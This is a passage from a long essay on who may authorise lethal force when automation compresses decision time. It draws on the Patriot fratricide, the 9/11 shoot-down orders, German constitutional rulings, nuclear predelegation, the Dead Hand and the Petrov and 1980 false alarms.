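The objection is that no one can foresee every case, and a busy sky produces more unusual cases than the deep sea. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. Nobody who approved its criteria had foreseen a British jet with a transponder that was not working descending towards a battery cut off from the wider air picture. The officer who switched the battery on had not written those criteria.

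Burak Oktenli, in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, calls the result an authority gap. He argues that if a system finishes an action before anyone can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority, and the commander is answerable for a decision they never made. This goes too far as a legal claim, because the rules of engagement did authorise the shot at the Tornado. But it describes the practical problem well, because no commander who knew what the target was would have approved it.

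Oktenli proposes three remedies:

- a separate mechanism, outside the AI, that checks whether the system has permission to act;
- a short pause before serious actions, after which the system aborts if no authorisation has arrived;
- more freedom for low-stakes actions than for lethal ones.

The pause suits a drone hunting for trucks, where missing a target does little harm, but in missile defence a failure to fire can get people killed. In January 2024 an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, at the same time as a returning friendly drone. Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died. Hawley has doubts about automatic mode but thinks it is necessary against a large missile raid, which would overwhelm operators who insisted on checking each shot.

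Oktenli's third remedy is easier to apply to air defence if commanders judge the stakes by the missiles and friendly aircraft in the sky. Automatic mode was reasonable for a battery expecting a hundred missiles and no friendly aircraft. It was a poor choice in Iraq because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Planners could have predicted that imbalance before the invasion, since their own air forces would be making the flights.

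## 11 September 2001: a shoot-down order that did not reach the pilots

The Patriot crews in Iraq could fire within seconds because their commanders had given them permission in advance. American fighter pilots had no such permission on 11 September 2001, when hijackers seized four airliners. Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to shoot down hijacked aircraft and believed that the pilots over Washington had the order, but they never received it. A second group of fighters, which Cheney didn't know about, took off with much freer instructions.

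The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, reconstructed the morning from tapes, logs, radar data and interviews. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, was responsible for air defence. Its Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS), in upstate New York, directed the fighters and reported to a regional headquarters in Florida, which reported to NORAD's headquarters in Colorado.

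Before 11 September, officers understood that an order to shoot down an airliner had to come from the President or the Secretary of Defense. Exercise planners assumed the airliner would be arriving from abroad, which would leave time to request the order. For an ordinary hijacking, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to ask the Pentagon's command centre for an escort, and the centre would seek approval from the Secretary's office. The fighters would follow five miles behind the airliner and watch it.

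Air traffic controllers in Boston skipped this procedure and telephoned NEADS directly. Its commander asked Major General Larry Arnold in Florida for permission to launch fighters, and Arnold told him to go ahead, saying "we'll get authorities later". That was a reasonable risk because a general can call fighters back, but it would have been much greater for a shoot-down.

### The morning minute by minute

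All times are a.m. Eastern. Some are the 9/11 Commission's estimates, and those from the Pentagon's conference call could be off by three minutes.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8:38 | NEADS learns that hijackers have American Airlines Flight 11 |
| 8:46 | American 11 hits the World Trade Center's North Tower |
| 9:03 | United Airlines Flight 175 hits the South Tower as NEADS first hears of its hijacking |
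| 9:34 | NEADS learns by chance that American Airlines Flight 77 is missing; FAA headquarters learns of the hijacking of United Airlines Flight 93 |
| 9:37 | American 77 hits the Pentagon |
| About 9:58 | Cheney reaches the conference room of the White House shelter and, as he and President George W. Bush remember it, calls Bush soon afterwards |
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania |
| 10:07 | NEADS first hears of the hijacking of United 93 |
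| Just after 10:10 | NEADS tells the fighters over Washington that they have "negative clearance to shoot" |
| 10:10–10:15 | Cheney authorises fighters to engage an aircraft reportedly 80 miles away |
| 10:12–10:18 | Cheney repeats the authorisation after a report that the aircraft is 60 miles away |
| 10:14–10:19 | A White House officer passes the authorisation to the Pentagon's command centre several times |
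| 10:18–10:20 | Bush confirms the authorisation in a two-minute call |
| 10:31 | Arnold's staff send the order to NEADS by instant message |
| 10:38 | The first fighter takes off from Andrews Air Force Base, outside NORAD's control |
| 10:39 | Cheney tells Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots have the order |
| 10:42 | More Andrews fighters begin to take off, with permission to shoot |

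The delays follow from these times.

| From | To | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAA headquarters learns of the hijacking of United 93 | NEADS learns of it | 33 minutes |
| United 93 crashes | Cheney first authorises an attack on it | 7–12 minutes |
| Cheney's first authorisation | The order reaches NEADS | 16–21 minutes |
| Bush's recorded confirmation | The order reaches NEADS | 11–13 minutes |
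| The order reaches NEADS | NEADS passes it to its pilots | Never |

NORAD officials later maintained that they would have stopped United 93, but the 9/11 Commission doubted it. If the passengers had not fought back, the aircraft would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. The shoot-down order reached NEADS at 10:31, 8 to 18 minutes later.

### Who had authorised the order

Bush and Cheney both said Bush had approved shoot-downs in the call Cheney made soon after reaching the conference room. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, remembered hearing Cheney tell the President that the fighters were up and would want to know what to do, and then say "Yes sir". But the 9/11 Commission found no document recording the call. Cheney's wife and chief of staff were taking notes nearby, and neither noted it. The surviving records are incomplete, so this doesn't prove that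 the call never happened.

Joshua Bolten, the deputy White House chief of staff, had heard nothing about an earlier approval. After Cheney had given the authorisation twice, Bolten suggested that he check with Bush, which led to the recorded call at 10:18. Bush's approval is therefore well documented from about 10:20, but the evidence that he had approved Cheney's first authorisation comes from the memories of three people.

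The gap matters because a vice president has no place in the military chain of command while the President can serve. Cheney could pass on Bush's decision but had no authority to make it himself. In Bunk History's oral history *We May Have to Shoot Down This Aircraft*, Commander Anthony Barnes recalls that Cheney was "without question" in charge in the shelter. It may well have felt that way, but that did not give Cheney command of the fighters.

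Suppose armed drones had been circling Washington instead of F-16s. An officer can accept an order because the voice is familiar and the story makes sense. A drone needs a list, written beforehand, of the offices whose orders it may obey, and each plausible list would have produced a different result:

- **Only the President.** On the documented times, the drones would have had no valid order before 10:18. Bush was on an aircraft, and his line to the shelter kept cutting out.
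- **The full legal chain.** An order that had to pass through the Secretary of Defense would have waited until at least 10:39. Rumsfeld had spoken to Bush shortly after 10:00, but they had not discussed shooting down aircraft.
- **The Vice President as well.** The drones would have accepted the order between 10:10 and 10:15, whether or not Bush had approved it.

Cryptography solves only part of this problem. A digital signature can show that a message came from the holder of a particular key and wasn't altered on the way, but not that the holder had spoken to the President ten minutes earlier on another line. Bush could have signed the approval himself if he had carried the equipment and had a working connection. The drones could also treat a vice president's order as provisional and drop it unless the President confirmed it within ten minutes. Bush's confirmation came three to ten minutes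 after Cheney's first authorisation, so the order would have remained in force, but a refusal could not have undone a shot already fired.

### A slow relay and a changing order

Cheney's order went from a military aide to a White House officer, to the Pentagon's conference call, and through NORAD to Arnold. Its route within NORAD remains unclear. General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, was travelling to his operations centre at the time. The FAA, which knew most about the hijacked aircraft, did not join the Pentagon's call until 10:17, and its representative had no access to senior officials. Meanwhile, people on a separate White House video conference were asking Bush for the same authority, and heard at 10:25 that he had given it.

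The condition for shooting changed as the order was passed down. The White House officer told the Pentagon that fighters could engage an aircraft if they could verify it was hijacked. Arnold's message to NEADS was to shoot down suspicious aircraft "if they do not respond". The first condition would have protected an airliner with a broken radio. The second might not have, and it might also have protected a hijacker who answered the radio calmly.

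The order caused confusion at NEADS, whose commander told the 9/11 Commission that he had not passed it on because he was unaware of its ramifications. The mission commander and the senior weapons director did not know how the pilots would, or should, carry it out. None of the three cited doubts about Cheney's authority to give the order. They had never trained for such an order. A history published by the U.S. Department of Defense describes shooting down an airliner full of Americans as a new mission for Air Force pilots. The pilots under NORAD's control were told only to identify each aircraft's type and tail number.

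Holding the order back did no harm, because all four hijacked aircraft had already crashed, and it might even have prevented a mistake. At about 10:30 the shelter received a report of another hijacked aircraft 5 to 10 miles away, and Cheney again gave the order to shoot. The aircraft was a medical helicopter. A pilot would probably have recognised it, but people had been passing on false reports all morning. NEADS had already sent fighters after American 11 half an hour after it crashed, and after a Delta flight that nobody had hijacked. But the officers at NEADS held the order back out of confusion, not because they knew the danger had passed, and hundreds of people could have died if there had been a fifth hijacked airliner.

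A data link would have delivered Cheney's order to a drone in about a second, with the wording intact, and the drone could have sent back a receipt. This would have helped, because at 10:39 Cheney told Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and had already "taken a couple of aircraft out". Both claims were wrong, and no one on the call could correct him.

Delivering the order faster would also have bypassed the people who stopped to ask what it meant. Cheney's first authorisation concerned an aircraft that had already crashed. The Secret Service got its reports from the FAA, which may have been watching United 93's projected route instead of its radar track. Besides an expiry time, an order to a machine would need to name the target or the area and define what counts as a failure to respond. Otherwise a drone could look for the nearest aircraft that fitted the description.

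### Two chains at once

The Andrews fighters belonged to the District of Columbia Air National Guard. Their commander, General David Wherley, had heard second-hand that the Secret Service wanted fighters in the air, so he called the Secret Service to check. The agent he reached was relaying instructions from a second agent, who was on another phone at the White House and said the instructions came from the Vice President. The fighters were to protect the White House and take out any aircraft that threatened the Capitol.

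Wherley translated this as "weapons free", by which he meant the lead pilot would decide when to shoot. Bush and Cheney later indicated that they had not known about these fighters. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone at NORAD's headquarters or the Pentagon's command centre knew about them that morning either.

By 10:45, two groups of armed fighters were flying over the same city under conflicting orders. One group was allowed to identify an aircraft but not shoot at it, while the other could shoot at its lead pilot's discretion. Whether an airliner that ignored a warning was shot down might have depended on which group reached it first.

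If both groups had been drones, each could have checked its own orders correctly and found nothing wrong. Only somebody who could see both sets of orders would have noticed the conflict. A shared record of every armed aircraft in the area, its orders and who issued them would therefore help more than stronger codes, and it would have helped the human commanders too.

Programming a drone that received both sets of orders to obey the most recent one might not be safe, because something like that rule went wrong that morning. NEADS sent fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia towards Washington without giving a distance or a target. A standard departure plan appeared to tell them to fly 60 miles due east, and the lead pilot and a local controller assumed that it replaced the original order. The fighters were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

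A rule to obey the highest office would also have failed, because both sets of instructions over Washington were said to come from the Vice President. It is probably safer to let either chain of command stop an attack, as with the drones that fly alongside fighters, although someone with a stolen key could then disarm the capital's defences.

### Germany's law on hijacked airliners

Germany tried to settle in advance who could give a shoot-down order. In January 2003 an armed man in a stolen light aircraft circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. Police evacuated the city centre, and two air force jets followed him. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed without resisting.

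Two years later, parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, which let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft as a last resort if someone meant to use it to kill people. Only the defence minister, or the cabinet member standing in, could give the order. Six people who often flew challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the shoot-down power void.

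The main reason was human dignity, which the German constitution treats as inviolable. Passengers on a hijacked aircraft can't escape or influence what happens to them. If the state shoots them down to save people on the ground, it uses their deaths as a means of rescuing others and treats them as objects. The judges rejected the main arguments for allowing this:

- Passengers do not consent to being shot down by boarding an aircraft.
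- A life has the same protection however little of it remains, so it doesn't matter that the passengers may be about to die anyway.
- Hostages do not become part of the weapon.
- Even if citizens had a duty to die for the survival of the state, these attacks would not threaten its survival.
- The state must protect people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

The Federal Constitutional Court also doubted that a minister could know enough to decide. Pilots and cabin crew testified that a fighter pilot sees little of what is happening inside an airliner, and that the situation on board can change within seconds. The people on board might also make the shot unnecessary, as the passengers of United 93 had done.

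The judges had no such objection to shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only attackers, who could save themselves by turning away. They still struck down the whole power, holding that the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in a domestic disaster. They did not decide how criminal law would treat someone who gave or carried out an unlawful shoot-down order. A minister might break the law in an emergency and answer for it in court, but an automatic air defence would have to be programmed with that decision beforehand, which would amount to the standing permission the court had ruled out.

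### Why the whole cabinet must decide

In 2012 the full Federal Constitutional Court, sitting because its two panels disagreed, relaxed the ban on military weapons so that the armed forces could use them as a last resort against a catastrophe that was under way or imminent. But it held that, in an emergency affecting more than one federal state, only the whole cabinet could send in the forces (Federal Constitutional Court, 2012). The following year it struck down the defence minister's power to decide alone in urgent cases, as its press release *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013) explains.

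The judges began with the text of Article 35, which gives this decision to the "Federal Government", defined in the constitution as the chancellor and the ministers together. Unlike some other articles, it doesn't let a different official act when time is short. Parliament therefore can't add an exception by ordinary law, and the cabinet can't hand its power to one minister. The defence minister's general command of the armed forces doesn't change this, because Article 35 is the more specific rule. The judges also refused to infer an unwritten emergency power, since the drafters had deliberately limited the use of soldiers at home after a long and bitter debate. The 2006 judgment had also reasoned that a decision by the whole cabinet gives more weight to the interests of the states, whose territory the forces would be entering without an invitation.

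One objection is that a cabinet can't meet in minutes. An airliner flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers the roughly 420 kilometres from Frankfurt to Berlin in 32 minutes. In that time, officials would have to recognise the hijacking, then reach and brief the ministers, who would have to agree. Justice Reinhard Gaier wrote in a separate opinion that giving such a decision to a slow collective body was "simply dysfunctional", but he agreed that the constitution required it. He thought the slowness showed that the constitution was never meant to let the forces use military weapons in these cases.

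The Federal Constitutional Court answered that a gap in protection could not justify departing from the constitution's clear text. Germany could close the gap by amending the constitution. Until it does, the cabinet can't grant authority before a crisis or deploy the armed forces before a catastrophe has begun to unfold.

The cabinet rule does less harm than it seems to in the case of hijacked airliners, because the 2006 judgment already forbids shooting down innocent passengers. Its advantage over the American improvisation is that a cabinet decision would have many witnesses, so nobody would need to reconstruct a private telephone call to learn who had approved the shot. The rule is much harder to defend for drones, which carry no passengers and may arrive with only a few minutes' warning.

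### Drones and the 2026 amendment

Germany has since sped up the decision for emergencies within a single state. Under the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), the government's bill to amend the Aviation Security Act, the defence ministry decides at the state's request and only has to inform the interior ministry. Previously the defence minister had to decide personally and consult the interior minister. The defence ministry can now delegate decisions about particular measures, for example to the head of the air force. The armed forces may also use weapons or jammers against drones to prevent a catastrophe.

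Parliament passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026). The cabinet rule still applies when an emergency affects more than one state.

Experts disagreed about the change at a hearing in January, recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 22. Sitzung* (2026). Heiko Stotz of the soldiers' association welcomed a shorter chain of command. Arnd Krummen of a police union warned of unclear responsibilities and possibly parallel command structures. Washington had similar problems in 2001. Simon Gauseweg, a legal scholar, expected little practical effect because the constitution sets a high threshold for using the armed forces. He said an attack on a nuclear power station or a dam might meet it, but not a threat to critical infrastructure in general.

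Who may order a shot therefore depends on the kind of incident. A drone over an airport is normally a police matter. If it threatens a catastrophe in one German state, the defence ministry or its delegate can act, and if it threatens several states, the cabinet must decide. A foreign military drone is a matter of national defence, and the armed forces may already shoot it down. But Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026) reports that the pilots of drones over Germany are often untraceable. An officer who sees a drone on the screen may then not know whose permission to ask for. The same problem would arise with an automatic anti-drone gun, and its designers would have to decide in advance what it does when nobody can tell who sent the drone.

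## Nuclear weapons: authority granted in advance and automatic launch

Designers of nuclear command systems also have to decide in advance what happens if an enemy's first strike kills everyone entitled to authorize a launch. They want the weapons always to work when a lawful order arrives, since otherwise an enemy might risk striking first. They also want the weapons never to go off without such an order, even if there is an accident, a false alarm or a rogue officer. Political scientists call this the always/never dilemma.

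Most safeguards against unauthorized launch make retaliation less certain, and most measures that protect retaliation make unauthorized launch more likely. A missile crew that has everything it needs to fire can still retaliate after the capital is destroyed, but it could also start a war by itself. If only the president holds the codes, no crew can launch on its own, but an enemy who kills the president may leave the country unable to retaliate.

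The two largest nuclear powers require different numbers of people to approve a launch while their leaders are alive. In the United States, the President decides alone, and the Secretary of Defense has no veto. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase that can transmit a permission code. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that command posts need the code from at least two of the three. This requirement helps restrain a reckless president, but an attack that killed two of the three would block the normal way of authorising a launch.

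### Eisenhower's predelegation

President Dwight Eisenhower authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, in case he was killed. Under the national security policy of 1956, only the President could grant such authority (*NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, The President and the Bomb). Later that year he let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the country. In late 1959 he approved broader instructions for the heads of several commands, including the Atlantic Command, the European Command and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and long-range missiles. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) gives this chronology.

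What a commander could do depended on the attack. The table follows documents that the National Security Archive obtained later.

| Situation | What a senior commander could do | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bombers or submarines about to strike the United States | Attack them with nuclear weapons without consulting the President | Only in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas |
| Major attack on U.S. forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces | Try to reach the President first; no automatic attack on Soviet territory |
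| Soviet strategic attack on the continental United States | The head of SAC could order an attack on Soviet territory | Try to reach the President first |

Commanders had to "make every effort" to consult the President, as far as the survival of their command allowed. Their authority lasted only until they could communicate with the President or a successor. They needed the President's specific approval to delegate it to subordinates, such as the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe.

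*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the drafts so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them. But the instructions allowed a nuclear response even to a non-nuclear attack on American forces abroad. If Soviet-bloc tanks had overrun the U.S. Army in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use a nuclear weapon, on his own judgement.

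If a successor had taken office an hour after an attack, he could have ended a commander's authority by getting through to him. If the commander had already launched a retaliatory strike, the successor could have recalled bombers but not ballistic missiles. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* instructed the Atlantic commander to warn the crews of his retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before reaching the target.

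### What later presidents changed

In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, an aide to John F. Kennedy, warned him that a subordinate facing a large Russian military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place, so they applied throughout the Cuban missile crisis, while he was closely supervising individual ships. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the President should decide. But in March 1964 McNamara recommended an updated version of the instructions, and Lyndon Johnson approved it. The National Security Archive found it "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. During that year's election campaign Johnson publicly denied that any such authority existed.

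The clearest narrowing of this advance authority came in October 1968, when President Johnson approved changes to the plan for responding to an attack if the President was dead or missing. According to declassified notes of a White House meeting, the plan had called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. The changes allowed a more limited response and restricted the response to a conventional attack to conventional weapons.

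Later arrangements remain secret. Research by Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst at the Brookings Institution, indicates that predelegation continued at least into the late 1980s. *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a 1998 Los Angeles Times article, cited unnamed sources who said some elements of it still existed. Nobody outside the government can say with confidence whether a commander today could lawfully launch without the President.

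### Coded locks

Predelegation makes it more likely that someone will be able to fire, while coded locks called permissive action links make it harder for the wrong person to do so. Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, many of which were on allied bases with only a few American guards. The lock keeps part of the arming mechanism disabled until someone enters the right code, so a soldier or thief who has the bomb but not the code cannot set it off. Later models shut down after several wrong attempts.

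Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the American and Russian militaries both had custody of all the codes for an all-out attack, despite a widespread belief that they needed to get them from their presidents. If so, the locks on the weapons restrained crews and junior officers but not the high command. Predelegation more or less requires the military to hold the codes, because a SAC commander with the President's permission but no codes could not have retaliated.

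Locks can also make officers worry about failing to fire in time. According to a well-known story, the U.S. Air Force kept the code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

Of the four forms of override, a lock gives the holder of the code only the power to refuse permission. Nobody can use the lock to abort once the code has been sent.

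### Britain's sealed letters

Britain's nuclear submarines can fire without a code from outside, since an attack might destroy London before anyone sent one. The Prime Minister instead gives each submarine's commander a sealed order, known as a letter of last resort.

Every new British Prime Minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the four missile submarines. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unread when the Prime Minister leaves office. A commander may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and that neither the Prime Minister nor a deputy chosen for this purpose can give an order. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that the commander's checks include listening for BBC Radio 4. The Prime Minister's options reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, leaving the decision to the commander and placing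 the submarine under an ally's command.

The letter can therefore forbid retaliation, whereas Eisenhower's instructions told commanders when they were allowed to fire. The letter also fills a gap in the British constitution, which provides no automatic successor to the Prime Minister. The submarine's commander still has to judge, from underwater and with very little information, whether the British state has ceased to exist. If a surviving minister had no working transmitter, the commander could not tell whether that minister was dead or only unable to send a message.

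Nobody ashore could override the commander at that point, but the commander can't launch alone. Other officers have to carry out parts of the procedure, and any of them could refuse. An officer who refused might be disobeying a lawful order, though there might be no court left to try the case.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, that can send a launch order after an attack has wiped out the leadership and the normal communication lines. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair later learned from Russians who had designed and operated the system that the first was a command rocket. In flight, it radioed a launch order to the second, an SS-18 in Kazakhstan.

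Three things had to be true before a surviving command post could order a retaliatory strike. They come from *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces:

1. The supreme commander had authorised this kind of strike beforehand, probably early in the conflict.
2. The equipment confirmed that communications with the supreme commander were gone.
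3. Sensors detected nuclear explosions on national territory.

The post could then send up the command rockets, which would broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they flew over the missile fields. Missiles in silos could launch without any action by their crews, so local crews could not block a launch by refusing to turn their keys.

### What the people in the bunker decided

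Accounts of Perimeter differ on how much was left to people. Blair described a small team that performed "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else was automatic. The journalist David Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of his book *The Dead Hand*, that Soviet leaders had second thoughts about a fully automatic design and left the decision to three duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground. Valery Yarynich, who helped build the system, also described officers as the last step in the process, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*.

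The team Blair describes and the officers Hoffman describes may well be the same people. If so, Blair and Hoffman disagree about whether those officers were free to decide. An officer ordered to complete a checklist once the sensors respond is able to refuse, but may not have the authority to do so.

Former Soviet officials also contradicted each other about the automatic version. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) quote General Andran Danilevich, who said the military had considered automatic triggers "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. Several others told the same interviewers that the trigger had been deployed but that the leadership would switch it on only in a crisis.

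Soviet documents cited in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode for the Dead Hand, which they would activate in a dangerous period after warning the adversary. The idea lacked support among the leadership, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated that way, so somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. This is the best-supported account, though Podvig says nobody knows how much autonomy the operators had. RAND nevertheless describes the Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight from national leaders. This is accurate if it means that dead leaders could not intervene, but readers could wrongly conclude that no person would be involved.

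Here is who could act under each arrangement after the leaders were dead or out of reach.

| Arrangement | Who could launch | Who could still stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eisenhower's instructions | A senior commander, within the limits | A successor who reached the commander in time; bombers could also turn back |
| British letter | The submarine's commander, with other officers | Those officers, by refusing |
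| Perimeter, on Podvig's account | Staff at a surviving command post | That staff, by refusing; silo crews might have no say |
| Perimeter's rejected automatic design | The equipment, once the set time ran out | Anyone able to send the stop order before then |

Perimeter had a reasonable purpose, which was to reduce the pressure on a leader to fire within minutes of an uncertain warning. The leader could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the missiles were real. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and no launch. But the second and third conditions could both be met without a Soviet-American war, for example if a nuclear accident also cut the communication lines. People in the bunker might work out what had happened, whereas an automatic trigger would have treated it as an attack.

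The system still exists. Ryabikhin reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was on duty, and also mentions an unconfirmed claim that its central component uses AI. It also remains useful as a threat. On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand in a public quarrel with Donald Trump. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines into position, according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025).

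### Stanislav Petrov's report

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States and then several more, five in all according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022). The alarm went automatically to the next command centre. Petrov's job was to assess what the satellites had detected and report to his superiors.

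Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Podvig lists three other reasons for Petrov's doubt: a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in a tense year, a real one would involve more than a handful of missiles, and the satellite system was new and known to give false alarms. Petrov reported the alarm as false. Investigators later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

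The alarm was already going up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, and Petrov's part was to add his opinion of it. Some later accounts instead describe him as overriding a launch, or something close to it. Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, writes that he did not report the alert up the chain of command. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* says he could lawfully have passed on the computer's data so that his superiors could launch a retaliatory strike.

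Petrov had no authority to launch or to forbid a launch, and nobody had ordered one. The command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were above him, and the political leadership was above them. Even if all of them had believed the alarm, they would probably have done no more at that stage than issue a preliminary command, which connects the communication lines needed to send a launch order. Soviet procedure then called for waiting until nuclear explosions confirmed the attack.

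Someone who countermands a launch has to overrule a superior's decision, probably against orders and with only minutes to act. Petrov, by contrast, was doing his job when he gave an honest assessment, and his superiors remained free to reject it. His report still took courage, because he could not be sure he was right, and a mistake could have left his country without warning of an attack. Podvig thinks the higher centres would probably have recognised the false alarm anyway.

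The Soviet record has other examples of people recognising a machine's mistake. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the missile forces, and only one obeyed. In January 1978 a radar commander showing his system to a visiting party official ran a training program without telling his superiors, and every higher command centre received warning of a Chinese missile attack. The early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

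Petrov's successors may have less information for judging a warning. Ryabikhin writes that the designers later removed the visual channel. They argued that experts had written the decision software, while operators were less well trained and subject to emotion. The software now sets the threat level and sends the warning, and the operator can use a separate line to argue that the warning is wrong.

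This could matter more if Russia has changed its launch policy. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use if there is reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 amendment extended this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the underlying procedures have not changed much. If they have changed, an officer in Petrov's position would be reporting to leaders who might act before anything exploded.

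### The American false alarms of June 1980

Petrov trusted his own evidence over the computer, but American officers in June 1980 acted on the computer's warning even though they also had good evidence of their own. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events from declassified papers, which disagree on some of the times. SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from some satellites and radars. They also had displays showing the attack assessment from NORAD, which received data from every sensor.

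| Time on 3 June (a.m.) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command centres |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
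| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the conference to a higher level |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |

A 47-cent computer chip had been inserting the digit 2 into messages that were supposed to show zero missiles. The error recurred three days later. SAC sent its crews out again, although NORAD had been trying to reproduce the error, and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had concluded that there was no attack.

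This was arguably a success, since nobody launched a weapon, starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse, and NORAD's staff corrected the display within three minutes. But the officers took another half hour to act fully on the correction, even though every command post was convinced the data were wrong, according to a Senate report. Their procedures covered what to do when missiles appeared on the display, but apparently had no step for an officer who didn't trust the display.

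### Whether a human launch decision is enough

During the false alarm of June 1980, officers were in the loop the whole time, but the warning they were discussing came from a faulty chip. The incident is evidence against relying on human control of the launch decision alone, although many governments and commentators hold that this control is enough to make AI acceptable in nuclear command.

In both 1980 and 1983, people could check the computer's warning against evidence the computer had not produced. Petrov had the picture from the sensors, and SAC had direct data and a telephone line to NORAD. AI software that merged satellite, radar and intelligence data into one assessment might be right more often but also remove that check. If headquarters used the same software, an officer who called to verify a warning would hear the same mistake, much as the Patriot crews of 2003 may have confirmed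 each other's error.

Better software might also make people less willing to doubt it. Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and the warning system always detects it, but also raises one false alarm every ten years. That makes 100 false alarms for each real one. If new software cut the false alarms to one every 100 years, an alarm would still be false ten times out of 11. But most officers would serve a whole career without seeing one, and would probably believe the first they saw. Soviet operators did see false alarms, and Podvig counts their low opinion of the equipment among the things that kept those alarms from becoming dangerous.

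These figures are only illustrative, and a crisis would raise the chance that an alarm was real. Fewer false alarms are safer, so the figures are not an argument against better warning software, though they are a reason to keep an independent source of data and to train officers to expect errors they have never seen.

Planning software raises a separate problem because it can influence a decision that the president still makes freely. A president with ten minutes to decide can consider only a few options, which staff or software have already selected. Software could influence the choice by leaving out the option to wait for confirmation, or by estimating that waiting would lose 80 percent of the missiles. Human staff can skew a list in the same way, but they can be questioned about their estimates, while Getto points out that current AI models can't reliably explain their reasoning.

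Under predelegation, software could affect who has the right to decide on a launch. A commander's authority might begin when communications equipment reports that the President is unreachable. If that report were wrong, a human would still make the decision, but it would be the commander, while the President was alive and trying to call.

### What the pledges and laws cover

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was their countries' first joint statement of this kind, but it was not a treaty, did not include Russia, and set up no means of verifying compliance. Getto writes that the Trump administration has rolled it back but gives no details, and neither government appears to have formally withdrawn it.

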